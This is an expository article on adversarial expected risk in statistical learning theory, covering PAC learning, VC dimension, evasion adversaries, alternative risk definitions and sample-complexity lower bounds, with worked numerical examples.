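# Adversarial expected risk: how a classifier is scored against a test-time adversary limited to nearby inputs, and when that score can be minimised

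## Learning from examples when test inputs can be altered

The adversarial expected risk of a classifier is the probability that an opponent can make the classifier err on a random input by replacing that input with a nearby one. A classifier is any rule that takes an input, such as an image or an email, and returns a label. The opponent acts only after training. The concept is part of statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of how much data a learner needs before its performance on old examples reliably predicts its performance on new ones. Most results about adversarial risk either extend a result from the older theory, which has no opponent, or show where such a result fails.

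### Risk, and learning by minimising it

The older theory starts from a probability distribution P over pairs (x, c), where x is an input and c is one of two labels, −1 or +1. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, use the example of medical images, where x is a scan and c records whether it shows a certain abnormality. The learner does not know P. It receives a training sample S of n examples drawn independently from P and must produce a hypothesis h, a function that labels every possible input, including those not in S.

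The 0-1 loss charges 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Its average over P is the ordinary risk of h, also called the natural risk:

L_P(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ c], for (x, c) drawn from P.

The expected risk of a classifier h is the probability that h gets a fresh example from the distribution P wrong. The learner cannot compute it without knowing P, but can compute the empirical risk L_S(h), the share of examples in the training set S that h gets wrong. In empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the learner fixes a hypothesis class H in advance, such as all linear classifiers or all neural networks of one architecture, and chooses a member of H with the fewest errors on S.

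Whether ERM works depends on H. If H contains every function from inputs to labels, one of the minimisers memorises S and outputs −1 everywhere else, so a perfect score on the training sample is no evidence of low true risk. For a single hypothesis fixed before seeing any data, the empirical risk does approach the true risk as n grows, much as the share of heads settles over many tosses of a coin. But ERM chooses a hypothesis after seeing S, and it selects for a good fit even though, among a great many hypotheses, some will fit S by luck.

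### Probably approximately correct

PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, is the standard framework for stating that a learner copes with this. The accuracy parameter ε limits how far the risk of the learned hypothesis may lie above the lowest risk in H, and the confidence parameter δ limits how often the learner may miss that target. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, at most one training sample in a hundred may lead to a hypothesis whose risk is more than five percentage points above the lowest in H. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, explains that "probably" allows for a sample that doesn't represent P, and "approximately" means the learner need not learn the labelling rule exactly.

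A class H is PAC learnable if some learner meets the target for every ε and δ with a number of examples that does not depend on P. The smallest such number is the sample complexity. This requirement is strong because the same sample size must work for every distribution, including those constructed to make learning hard. The only assumption is that training and test examples come from the same P.

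In the realizable setting, the lowest risk in H is zero, and the learner must get its risk down to ε. In the agnostic setting, there is no assumption about how well H fits, so the labels may be noisy and the class may be a poor choice. The learner must then come within ε of the lowest risk in H. If ε is 0.02, for example, a hypothesis that errs 30% of the time succeeds when the best one in H errs 28% of the time.

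For a finite class in the realizable setting the whole argument takes three lines. A hypothesis with risk above ε labels n independent examples correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). If H has |H| members, the chance that any of the bad ones survives the sample is at most |H|·e^(−εn). That falls to δ or below once

n ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For a million hypotheses, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives 369 examples. It uses the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, so squaring that number only doubles its term. But most classes that people use are infinite, and the formula is useless for those as it stands.

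### VC dimension

Even an infinite class of classifiers can label n points in at most 2^n ways, and often in far fewer. The number of labellings is a more useful measure of the class than the number of classifiers in it. A class H shatters a set of points if its members produce every possible labelling of them. The VC dimension of H, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that H shatters, or infinity if there is no largest.

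Sutherland (2025) works through the simplest case, thresholds on a line, in *Growth Functions and VC Dimension*. The threshold at a labels x as +1 if x ≥ a and as −1 otherwise. A single point can get either label, depending on the choice of a. With two points, no threshold labels the left one +1 and the right one −1. So the VC dimension is 1, although there are as many thresholds as real numbers.

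A halfspace classifier cuts space with a flat boundary: h(x) is the sign of w·x + b, for a weight vector w and an offset b. In the plane the boundary is a straight line, and the VC dimension is 3. The corners of a triangle can get any labelling, because a line can cut off any one corner from the other two. Four points cannot. Either one of them lies inside the triangle that the others form, and no line isolates it, or the four make a quadrilateral, and no line puts one pair of opposite corners on one side and the other pair on the other. (Points that fall on a common line fail for similar reasons.)

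The same reasoning gives a VC dimension of k + 1 in k dimensions. A linear classifier can shatter the k + 1 points made up of the origin and the k unit vectors, one along each axis. Any labelling can be produced by setting each weight equal to the label wanted at its unit vector, and b to half the label wanted at the origin. At the origin, b alone determines the label, and at a unit vector, b is too small to change the sign given by the weight. No k + 2 points can be shattered, because by Radon's theorem they can be split into two groups whose convex hulls overlap, and no flat boundary can separate such groups. A linear classifier on scans of 10,000 pixels therefore has VC dimension 10,001.

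The bridge from VC dimension to sample size is the Sauer-Shelah lemma, which Norbert Sauer and Saharon Shelah published independently in 1972. Write Π_H(n) for the largest number of label patterns that H produces on any n points, and d for its VC dimension. Up to n = d the count doubles with every new point. Beyond d, according to the lemma, it grows no faster than a polynomial of degree d:

Π_H(n) ≤ C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d) ≤ (en/d)^d, for n ≥ d ≥ 1,

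where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n, and e ≈ 2.718. Thresholds meet the first bound exactly: n distinct points leave n + 1 places to cut. For lines in the plane and 100 points the first bound is 166,751 patterns, out of roughly 10^30 conceivable ones.

The pattern count can now stand in for |H|. The swap takes some care, because the patterns depend on the same sample that the learner is using, but it goes through, and the logarithm of the count is at most d·ln(en/d), which grows much more slowly than n. In Sutherland's version, with probability at least 1 − δ, the risk of the ERM hypothesis exceeds the lowest risk in H by at most

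√((2d/n)(ln n + 1 − ln d)) + √((2/n) ln(2/δ)).

For lines in the plane, with 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.10. That is a modest guarantee for such a simple class, but it holds for every P, and the actual gap may be far smaller when P is favourable.

### How many examples are enough

Sharper arguments have since settled the sample sizes up to constant factors. Ben-David and colleagues recount the history. The optimal number is of order

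(d + log(1/δ)) / ε in the realizable setting, and (d + log(1/δ)) / ε² in the agnostic setting,

or d/ε and d/ε² for short. At ε = 0.01 the extra factor of 1/ε is a factor of 100. It has a simple source. When some hypothesis in H is perfect, a single mistake disqualifies a rival, and a rival with risk above ε makes a mistake about once in every 1/ε examples. When every hypothesis makes mistakes, the learner has to compare error rates that differ by only ε, which is like telling a fair coin from a slightly biased one, and that takes about 1/ε² tosses.

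ERM reaches the agnostic rate. In the realizable setting, it can need an extra factor of log(1/ε) on the d term, and for some classes so can any learner that must output a member of H. Steve Hanneke's *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015) removed this factor with a learner that may output a classifier from outside H. In ordinary learning, this improves the rate by only a logarithmic factor. Montasser's *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) starts from the basic fact that a class is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite, in which case ERM is sufficient to learn it.

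### An opponent at test time

All of this assumes that test inputs arrive exactly as P produced them, but an attacker can interfere with the data before or after training. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data, for instance by adding mislabelled messages to the collection that a spam filter learns from. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input that the trained classifier is about to label, as when a spammer rewords a message until it gets through. Gourdeau credits the distinction to *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), work that first appeared in 2013. The OECD's summary of the attack taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute, still lists evasion and poisoning as separate kinds.

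Adversarial expected risk assumes an evasion adversary, which alters only the test inputs. The training sample still comes from P, so we can use it in the counting arguments above.

Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, put the contest into PAC form. A nearness relation R, which the learner knows, fixes what the adversary may do: R is a set of pairs (x, y), and the adversary may replace x by y only if the pair is in R. The inputs that the adversary may present in place of x form the neighbourhood N(x), which is never empty. The moves come in this order:

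1. The learner receives a clean training sample from P.
2. The learner chooses h and cannot revise it afterwards.
3. A fresh test example (x, c) comes from P.
4. The adversary, who sees x, c and h, picks any y in N(x).
5. The classifier receives y, without x, and returns h(y). The answer is right only if h(y) = c, the label that came with the original input.

The adversary moves last and knows everything, including h, so keeping h secret does not lower the risk. An example counts as an error if N(x) contains even one input that h labels wrongly, however hard that input is to find. The adversarial expected risk is the probability of such an error. When N(x) contains only x, this is ordinary classification. Cullina and colleagues asked how much data a learner needs to come close to the lowest adversarial expected risk in H, and they describe their bounds as the first for PAC learning with an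 adversary.

Most experimental work is about images whose pixels may each change by a small amount. If each pixel has a brightness between 0 and 1, and the adversary can raise or lower it by at most γ, then N(x) is the set of all y with |y_i − x_i| ≤ γ for every pixel i, called an ℓ∞ ball. When γ is small enough, a person sees no difference between x and y. Gourdeau reproduces an often-used example from a 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues, in which a slight perturbation makes a classifier label a school bus as an ostrich.

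A linear classifier shows how such small changes can add up. Suppose it multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by +1 or −1, adds the results and an offset, and picks the label from the sign of the total. With γ = 0.01, the adversary can change every pixel by a hundredth of its range in whichever direction pushes the total toward the opposite sign. Together these changes move the total by 100, which is enough to flip the label of any image whose total was less than 100 from zero.

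## The definition of adversarial expected risk

In the pixel example, the risk includes both the images that the linear classifier mislabels without any changes and those whose predicted label the adversary can flip. The general definition replaces the pixel budget with an arbitrary relation and the linear classifier with an arbitrary classifier h.

### From a relation to a risk

In terms of the nearness relation R, the neighbourhood of an input x is

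N(x) = {y : (x, y) ∈ R}.

Cullina and colleagues rule out empty neighbourhoods, but R need not be symmetric, and N(x) need not contain x itself.

In most work, the pair (x, y) is in R when d(x, y) ≤ γ for some distance d and budget γ, so N(x) is a ball around x. But many realistic adversaries can't be described this way. For linear classifiers, Cullina and colleagues take N(x) = x + B, where B is a fixed convex set of changes that may be unbounded. Suppose x lists how often each word occurs in an email, and a spammer can add words but not delete them. If the counts can be any real numbers, B is the set of vectors with no negative entries. No distance and budget could produce this relation, because distance is symmetric and this spammer can go from x to y but not back.

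*On The Existence of The Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2021) describes adversaries that multiply each coordinate by a factor between 1 − γ and 1 + γ, rotate the input slightly, or replace a character in a string. Scaling cannot change a black pixel, which has value 0, and the adversary cannot always reverse a change it makes to other pixels. With γ = 0.1, it can lower a pixel from 1 to 0.9, but it can raise a pixel from 0.9 only to 0.99.

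For a single example (x, c), the adversarial loss of h is

max over y in N(x) of 1(h(y) ≠ c),

where 1(·) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. A single mislabelled y in N(x) makes the maximum 1. The label c is still the one that came with x, though some rival definitions use the altered input's own true label instead.

The last step averages this loss over P:

L_P(h, R) = E[ max over y in N(x) of 1(h(y) ≠ c) ] = Pr[ h(y) ≠ c for some y in N(x) ].

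The two forms agree because the expectation of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1. If R is the identity relation, which pairs each input only with itself, then N(x) = {x} and L_P(h, R) is the natural risk L_P(h). *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) starts from the probability form. It also permits empty neighbourhoods, and an example with an empty neighbourhood never counts as an error.

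### When a classifier handles an example

Say that h handles the example (x, c) if and only if h gives the label c to every input in N(x). The loss is 0 when h handles the example and 1 when it does not, so

L_P(h, R) = 1 − Pr[ h handles (x, c) ].

Awasthi and colleagues call a classifier certifiably robust at x if it gives the same label to every point in the ball around x. A classifier can be certifiably robust at an example without handling it, because the label may be wrong. For instance, a classifier that always answers +1 is certifiably robust everywhere but handles no example whose label is −1.

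The risk is zero if and only if h handles (x, c) almost surely, meaning that the examples on which it fails have total probability zero. Failures on examples that P never draws do not affect the risk.

Often no classifier can withstand the adversary on almost every example. If two examples with opposite labels have neighbourhoods that share an input, h must give that input a single label and so fails on at least one of the two. If both examples have positive probability, the minimum adversarial risk is therefore positive. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, remark that a Bayes classifier, which has the lowest natural risk of all classifiers, can still have positive adversarial risk. When the neighbourhoods are balls of radius γ in Euclidean space, zero adversarial risk is possible only if the two classes lie at least 2γ apart.

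### Five examples on a line

For example, let the inputs be the integers, and let P assign probability 1/5 to each of five labelled examples: 1 and 2 with the label −1, and 4, 5 and 8 with the label +1. The adversary may move an input by at most one, so N(x) is the set of integers y with |x − y| ≤ 1. We compare two classifiers, one that answers +1 on inputs of 3 or more and one that answers +1 on inputs of 4 or more. Both answer −1 on all other inputs.

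| x | Label c | N(x) | Labels from "+1 from 3 up" | Labels from "+1 from 4 up" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0, 1, 2 | −1, −1, −1 | −1, −1, −1 |
| 2 | −1 | 1, 2, 3 | −1, −1, **+1** | −1, −1, −1 |
| 4 | +1 | 3, 4, 5 | +1, +1, +1 | **−1**, +1, +1 |
| 5 | +1 | 4, 5, 6 | +1, +1, +1 | +1, +1, +1 |
| 8 | +1 | 7, 8, 9 | +1, +1, +1 | +1, +1, +1 |

Both classifiers label all five original inputs correctly, so both have natural risk 0. The adversary can make each one mislabel exactly one of the five examples, so both have adversarial risk 1/5. The classifiers differ only at the input 3, which has probability 0 under P, so h(3) doesn't affect the natural risk. But h(3) matters for the adversarial risk, because the adversary can move both 2 and 4 to 3. Since those two examples have opposite labels, no classifier can have adversarial risk below 1/5. The two classes are exactly 2γ apart, which is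 still too close for an adversarial risk of 0 when the adversary can move inputs by the full distance γ.

Random noise would cause fewer errors than the adversary. If the replacement were a uniformly random member of N(x), the classifier "+1 from 3 up" would err only when x = 2 and its replacement is 3, which has probability 1/5 × 1/3 = 1/15. The maximum in the definition counts every draw of x = 2 as an error, so the adversarial expected risk is 1/5.

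### A larger relation never lowers the risk

Cullina and colleagues prove early on that giving the adversary more options cannot help the classifier. Take two relations with R₁ ⊆ R₂, and write N₁(x) and N₂(x) for the neighbourhoods. Every pair in R₁ is also in R₂, so N₁(x) ⊆ N₂(x) for every x. A maximum over a larger set is at least as large, which means that for every example

max over y in N₁(x) of 1(h(y) ≠ c) ≤ max over y in N₂(x) of 1(h(y) ≠ c).

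Taking expectations on both sides gives L_P(h, R₁) ≤ L_P(h, R₂). This holds for every h in a hypothesis class H, so the infimum of the risk over H is also no larger under R₁ than under R₂.

If N(x) always contains x, then R contains the identity relation, and the adversarial risk is at least the natural risk. When a distance and a budget define N(x), the risk never decreases as the budget grows. On the five-example line, both threshold classifiers have risk 0, 1/5, 3/5 and 4/5 at budgets 0, 1, 2 and 3. The classifier that always predicts +1 has risk 2/5 at every budget, because moving the input never changes its prediction. It is worse than the threshold classifiers at budget 1 but better at budget 2, so the order of two classifiers can reverse as the relation grows.

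The result also lets us use a risk bound for one kind of adversary to bound the risk against another. For example, if an adversary may change each pixel of a 10,000-pixel image by up to 0.01, the largest change has Euclidean length √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1, so each neighbourhood lies inside a Euclidean ball of radius 1. A classifier with risk 0.2 against the Euclidean adversary with budget 1 therefore has risk at most 0.2 against the per-pixel adversary. If neither adversary's relation contains the other's, this argument gives no bound in either direction.

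### Natural error plus boundary error

Suppose now that N(x) always contains x, so that the adversary may leave the input alone. An example can then count as an error in two ways that never occur together. Either h already mislabels x, or h labels x correctly but gives a different label to some other y in N(x). Adding the two probabilities gives

L_P(h, R) = L_P(h) + Pr[ h(x) = c, and h(y) ≠ h(x) for some y in N(x) ].

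*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) calls the second term the boundary error. On the line at budget 1, both threshold classifiers have a risk of 0 + 1/5, all of it boundary error. At budget 2, their risk is 0 + 3/5, while the classifier that always predicts +1 has a risk of 2/5 + 0, all of it natural error. In a similar example from the paper, the Bayes classifier has the lowest natural error but a large adversarial risk, while a classifier that always predicts "positive" has the lowest adversarial risk but a large natural error.

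The name "boundary error" comes from geometry. *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees* (2024) defines it as the probability that h labels x correctly but x lies within the budget of the decision boundary, the surface where the score behind h equals zero. This agrees with the term above if the score is continuous, the neighbourhoods are balls in Euclidean space and a score of exactly zero counts as an error, because any path inside the ball from a correctly labelled point to a mislabelled one must cross the surface. Strings and integers have no such surface, but we can still check whether a neighbourhood contains two different labels.

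In Euclidean space, the boundary error is the probability of the correctly labelled examples in a thin strip along the decision boundary. For a small budget γ and a smooth distribution, that probability is roughly proportional to γ times the length of the boundary, with more weight where examples are dense. A long, winding boundary therefore adds to the error wherever it passes near examples. *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (2021) gives an exact version of this relationship by writing the adversarial risk as the ordinary risk plus a term called a pre-perimeter. Minimising the adversarial risk then becomes a regularisation problem, in which the learner balances errors on the data against the size of the boundary.

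The split fails if x need not belong to N(x). Cullina and colleagues allow this case, which describes an adversary that has to change the input. Suppose the adversary on the five-example line adds exactly 1 to every input, so that N(x) = {x + 1}. The classifier "+1 from 5 up" mislabels the original input 4, so its natural risk is 1/5. But the adversary turns that 4 into a 5, which the classifier labels correctly, as it does the other four shifted inputs, so its adversarial risk is 0. The adversarial error no longer includes the natural error, so both the split and the inequality between the two risks fail.

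### The risk as the adversary's best result

The definition so far treats each example on its own. One can also describe the adversary by a single plan for all examples. A strategy is a function a that assigns to every example (x, c) an input a(x, c) in N(x). The adversary picks it after seeing h, and

L_P(h, R) = sup over strategies a of Pr[ h(a(x, c)) ≠ c ].

Any strategy's success probability is at most L_P(h, R), because N(x) contains a mislabelled input whenever the strategy fools h on an example. A strategy a reaches this bound if a(x, c) is a mislabelled member of N(x) when there is one and any member of N(x) otherwise, because it then fools h on every example that h does not handle. Against "+1 from 3 up" at budget 1, the strategy that moves 2 to 3 and leaves every other input unchanged succeeds with probability 1/5.

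An adversary can fool a classifier more often if its strategy can depend on the example. At budget 2, an adversary that had to add the same number to every input could fool "+1 from 3 up" with probability at most 2/5, by adding 2 each time. An adversary that can shift each example differently moves 1 and 2 up and 4 down, and fools the classifier with probability 3/5.

Pydi and Jog found several versions of this supremum in the literature. In one, the adversary is a function, as above. In another, it may choose the replacement at random. In a third, it may replace the whole distribution of inputs within each class, provided that no probability mass moves further than γ. These adversaries are listed from weakest to strongest, so their risks could in principle differ, and Pydi and Jog note that the conditions for equality had not been studied. They prove that the function and distribution versions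 give the same risk as the original definition when the neighbourhoods are closed balls and the set that h labels +1 is a Borel set, meaning one that can be built from open sets with countably many set operations. The randomised version lies between the two, so it has the same value. They also show that some strategy attains the supremum.

The limit must apply to each move separately, because limiting only the average move can allow a higher risk. If the adversary on the line only had to keep its average move to 1, it could leave 5 and 8 alone and move 2 to 3, 1 to 3 and 4 to 2. The five distances add up to 5, an average of 1, and "+1 from 3 up" would err with probability 3/5 instead of 1/5.

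### When the expectation exists

The best strategy picks a mislabelled neighbour for each x, and nothing in that recipe ensures that the resulting set of fooled examples has a probability. P assigns probabilities only to the measurable sets, a collection that in infinite spaces usually leaves some sets out. For a fixed label c, let W be the set of inputs to which h gives the other label. The examples with label c that count as errors are those with x in

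{x : N(x) meets W} = union over y in W of {x : (x, y) ∈ R}.

With a fixed number of pixels and 256 brightness levels, there are only finitely many digital images, so we can take every set of them to be measurable. But most of the theory lets the inputs be vectors of real numbers. W is then usually uncountable, and an uncountable union of measurable sets need not be measurable.

If the balls are open, with d(x, y) < γ, their union is an open set for any set W, and therefore measurable. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2023), in *On the Existence of Solutions to Adversarial Training in Multiclass Classification*, contrast this with closed balls, for which the integral that defines the risk may not exist if only the Borel sets are measurable.

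Pydi and Jog give a counterexample in three dimensions. It uses the known fact that a flat square contains a Borel set S whose projection onto one side of the square is not Borel. They bend the square into half a cylinder of radius γ around a straight axis parallel to that side, so every point of the bent copy of S is at distance exactly γ from the axis. A closed ball of radius γ centred on the axis can therefore meet the bent set only at points directly across from the ball's centre, and it does so exactly when the centre lies in the projection of the bent set onto the axis. This projection is a copy of the original one. If h labels the bent set +1 and everything else −1, the points on the axis that the adversary can move into the +1 region therefore form a set that is not Borel.

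Enlarging the collection of measurable sets fixes this problem. The problematic unions are still universally measurable, which means that every finite measure on the Borel sets extends to them uniquely. Pydi and Jog conclude that the risk is well defined for closed balls and Borel classifiers once P is extended in this way. Awasthi and colleagues go further, showing that in Euclidean space the set of points within γ of W is universally measurable whenever W is. One can then expand a set by γ, take its complement and expand again without leaving the collection, as their proofs require. The extended version of their paper also corrects an error in the original conference paper about measurability in general metric spaces.

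When both classes have probability densities in Euclidean space, open and closed balls give the same risk, because the points that a closed ball adds have volume zero, as Pydi and Jog show. The choice does matter for the five-example line, which has no densities. With |x − y| < 1 in place of |x − y| ≤ 1, each integer's only neighbour is itself, and the risk of both threshold classifiers drops from 1/5 to 0.

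For a general relation, one has to assume something about R. In a footnote, Cullina and colleagues require {x : (x, y) ∈ R} to be measurable for each y. This is enough if there are only countably many inputs, because the union above is then countable, but it is not enough for real-valued inputs. For example, let V be a subset of the interval [0, 1] that has no well-defined length. The adversary must replace x by x + 2 if x is in V and by x + 4 if x is elsewhere in [0, 1], and it leaves all other inputs alone. Each y can come from at most two inputs, so the footnote's condition holds. Now draw x uniformly from [0, 1], always with the label −1, and let h answer +1 on the interval [2, 3] and −1 everywhere else. The adversary succeeds exactly when x is in V, so the risk would have to be the length of V, which is not well defined. This happens even though h is a simple classifier, and extending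 P as before does not help.

Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) make a stronger assumption, that {x : N(x) meets A} is measurable for every measurable set A. This rules out the adversary just described. Where single points are measurable, as in Euclidean space, the 2018 footnote's condition is the special case A = {y}, so it is strictly weaker. Closed balls in three dimensions satisfy the 2018 condition but fail the 2026 one if only Borel sets count as measurable. If all universally measurable sets count, closed balls satisfy both conditions, by the theorem of Awasthi and colleagues.

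Even the stronger condition covers only a classifier fixed in advance. A learned classifier depends on the training sample, so its adversarial risk is also random. Hanneke and Shaeiri therefore also assume that the loss is jointly measurable in the sample and the test example, and they point out that a finite VC dimension does not guarantee this.

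## What counts as an error when the true label may change

The adversarial loss compares h(y) with c, the label of the original input x, even if the true label of y is different. On the five-example line, the adversary may move 4 to 3. If the true label of 3 is −1, a classifier that outputs −1 there is correct, but the loss still counts this as an error.

To state the alternatives, suppose that a function t, the true concept, gives every input its correct label, so that c = t(x) for every example from P. The standard risk is then

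L_P(h, R) = Pr[ h(y) ≠ t(x) for some y in N(x) ].

The error-region risk compares h(y) with the truth at y:

ER_P(h, R) = Pr[ h(y) ≠ t(y) for some y in N(x) ].

The prediction-change risk compares h(y) with the classifier's own answer at x:

PC_P(h, R) = Pr[ h(y) ≠ h(x) for some y in N(x) ].

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts the literature this way and calls the standard risk "corrupted-instance" risk. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) calls the standard risk "constant in the ball" and the error-region risk "exact in the ball".

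### When the definitions agree

Suppose t(y) = t(x) for every y in N(x). Then h(y) ≠ t(y) exactly when h(y) ≠ t(x), so the same points in N(x) are errors under both definitions. If this condition on t holds for almost every x drawn from P, the standard and error-region risks are equal for every h.

The same argument applies when the true label t is constant on most neighbourhoods N(x), but not all. Let η be the probability that N(x) contains some y with t(y) ≠ t(x). The two losses can differ only on those inputs, so the two risks differ by at most η. The standard risk of t itself is η, so a minimiser of the standard risk over a class that contains t has standard risk at most η, and therefore error-region risk at most 2η.

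On the five-example line with budget 1, suppose the true label is +1 only for inputs of 4 or more. The true label then changes within the neighbourhood of only one of the five examples, the one at 4, so η = 1/5.

| Classifier | Standard risk | Error-region risk | Prediction-change risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 from 4 up (the truth) | 1/5 | 0 | 1/5 |
| +1 from 3 up | 1/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 |
| always +1 | 2/5 | 3/5 | 0 |

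The standard definition counts the move from 4 to 3 as an error by the true classifier, although that classifier labels 3 correctly. The classifier "+1 from 3 up" mislabels only the input 3, which the adversary can reach from both 2 and 4, so its error-region risk is 2/5. The standard definition does not count the move from 4 as an error for this classifier, because h(3) = +1 is the original label of 4. Either risk can therefore be larger. The classifier "+1 from 3 up" minimises the standard risk, but its error-region risk is exactly 2η.

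The prediction-change risk does not depend on the true label, so it is zero for a constant classifier. If x always belongs to N(x), the prediction-change risk is at most the standard risk, because when h gives both labels within N(x), one of them must differ from t(x). The standard risk is at most the natural risk plus the prediction-change risk. The standard and prediction-change risks are therefore equal when h is right on almost every unaltered input.

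*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) calls the prediction-change risk the "boundary susceptibility probability" and allows noisy labels. It shows that the gap between a classifier's standard risk and the lowest natural risk is, up to constant factors, the ordinary excess risk plus the boundary susceptibility probability. The constants are mild because each input whose neighbourhood contains both of h's labels contributes between 1/2 and 1 to the gap. The adversary can force an error there whatever the label is, while the Bayes classifier errs at most half the time.

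The three risks can differ much more than they do on the line. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody worked them out for monotone conjunctions, which are classifiers on strings of bits that output +1 if every bit in some chosen set is 1, and −1 otherwise. Suppose the true conjunction uses 4 bits, the learned one uses those 4 plus 16 unnecessary ones, and inputs are uniformly random. The natural risk is about 6%. Against an adversary that may flip up to five bits, their formulas give a prediction-change risk of about 2%, a standard risk of about 8% and an error-region risk of 100%. The error-region risk is 100% because the adversary can always set the 4 relevant bits to 1, which makes the true label +1, and still has a flip left to turn one of the other 16 to 0 if they are all 1, so that the learned conjunction outputs −1. Under the standard definition that output is usually correct, because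 the original input's label is usually −1.

### Learning the truth where there is no data

A training example (x, c) contains all the label information the learner needs for the standard loss, because c is the required answer everywhere in N(x). For the error-region loss, the learner needs the true labels of x's neighbours, which the training sample may not provide.

In the five-example line, "+1 from 3 up" and "+1 from 4 up" agree on every input that can be drawn from P, so no amount of data can distinguish them. Whatever label the learner gives 3 is wrong for one of these two rules, and if that rule is the true one, the learner's error-region risk is at least 2/5. Gourdeau and colleagues prove a general version for bit strings. Even if the adversary can flip only one bit, no class is learnable under every distribution from a number of examples polynomial in the string's length, unless the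 class has at most two members and these disagree everywhere. For the standard risk, by contrast, Hanneke and Shaeiri obtain guarantees that hold for every distribution, and *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) gives a sample size of order d/ε.

Their proof, like most proofs of lower bounds for error-region learning, uses a triangle inequality. If two candidate truths t₁ and t₂ disagree at some y in N(x), then h is wrong at y under one of them. The error-region risks of h against t₁ and t₂ therefore sum to at least the error-region risk of t₁ against t₂. To show that a learner fails, it is enough to find two truths that agree on the sample but disagree somewhere within the adversary's reach of many inputs.

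### Exponential sample sizes in high dimension

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning*, show that the trouble arises for ordinary distributions as well as contrived ones. Their examples under Euclidean distance include Gaussians with equal spread in all k directions and uniform distributions on a sphere, ball or cube. They also consider inputs with k independent coordinates, where the distance is the number of changed coordinates. They scale distances so that a typical input has length about k, and study budgets γ that grow more slowly than k, which means the adversary changes a vanishing fraction of the input as k grows.

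These distributions all show concentration of measure. For any set with probability at least 1/2, the inputs further than γ from it have total probability at most a₁·e^(−a₂γ²/k), for constants a₁ and a₂. An adversary whose budget is a large multiple of √k can therefore reach the set from almost all inputs. The neighbourhood of a much smaller set also grows quickly as the budget increases. In their 2018 paper, the same three researchers calculated that if a classifier errs on 1% of uniformly random strings of 10,000 bits, an adversary can raise its error-region risk to 50% by flipping about 117 bits, and to 99% by flipping about 234.

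The lower bound also needs a class with pairs of concepts that disagree on a region of any chosen probability, down to one exponentially small in k. Halfspaces through the origin have such pairs under the Gaussian, because one can tilt the boundary by a tiny angle. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Given a sample size n, choose two concepts that disagree on a region with probability about 1/(100n). With probability at least 0.99 the sample misses this region, and the learner cannot tell the two apart.
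2. Under at least one of the two truths, the learned h therefore has natural risk of at least order 1/n in more than 49% of samples.
3. By concentration, a set of that probability lies within C·√(k ln n) of 99% of all inputs, for some constant C. An adversary with that budget can push 99% of inputs into the region where h errs.
4. A learner that succeeds must therefore have n large enough that C·√(k ln n) exceeds γ, which means n > e^(γ²/(C²k)).

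At γ = k^(3/4) the required sample size is exponential in √k, and a learner that must withstand every budget growing more slowly than k needs a sample size exponential in k. Around γ = √k the lower bound on sample size is only a constant. The result holds even if the learner only has to reduce its error-region risk to 0.9, and only in 51% of samples. Diochnos and colleagues also show that it holds for at least half of all halfspaces through the origin, not just for a few hard choices of the true labelling rule.

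The comparison is uneven, so it does not show that the standard risk is far easier to learn. Under the same scaled Gaussian, a typical input lies at a distance of order √k from the boundary of any halfspace through the origin. Once γ is much larger than √k, almost every neighbourhood crosses that boundary, so every such halfspace has a standard risk close to 1. A learner can then come within ε of the lowest standard risk among them by picking any of them. The 2019 paper leaves open when a learner can make the total standard risk small, rather than just the excess.

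### Conjunctions and the adversary's budget

For monotone conjunctions under the uniform distribution, a much weaker adversary is enough to rule out robust learning from polynomially many examples. Gourdeau and colleagues showed in 2019 that this happens once the budget γ grows faster than the logarithm of the string length k. In *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022) strengthened the result by proving that the sample size must be at least exponential in γ. Gourdeau's thesis states the bound as 2^(κγ) for any κ < 2 and large enough k. The bound also applies to any class that contains the monotone conjunctions, such as linear classifiers. All these bounds are for the error-region risk.

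The proof uses two conjunctions of 2γ bits each that share no bits. Let γ = 10, so each uses 20 bits. A random string satisfies each conjunction with probability 2^(−20), about one in a million. With probability about 0.83, both conjunctions label every string in a sample of 100,000 as −1. Yet the adversary can usually make the two disagree by satisfying just one of them. For each conjunction, 59% of random strings have at least ten 1s among its 20 bits, and the adversary can set the remaining ten or fewer to 1 without changing the other conjunction's bits. The adversary can therefore satisfy at least one of the two for about 1 − 0.41², or 83%, of all strings. The error-region risk of one conjunction against the other is thus about 0.83, and by the triangle inequality the learned classifier has a risk of at least 0.41 against one of them.

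Which classifier counts as good here depends on the definition of risk. Suppose either conjunction is the truth. The classifier that always answers −1 has a standard risk of about one in a million and an error-region risk of 0.59, while the truth has a standard risk of 0.59 and an error-region risk of 0. Under the standard definition, the learner has nothing left to learn from those 100,000 negative examples.

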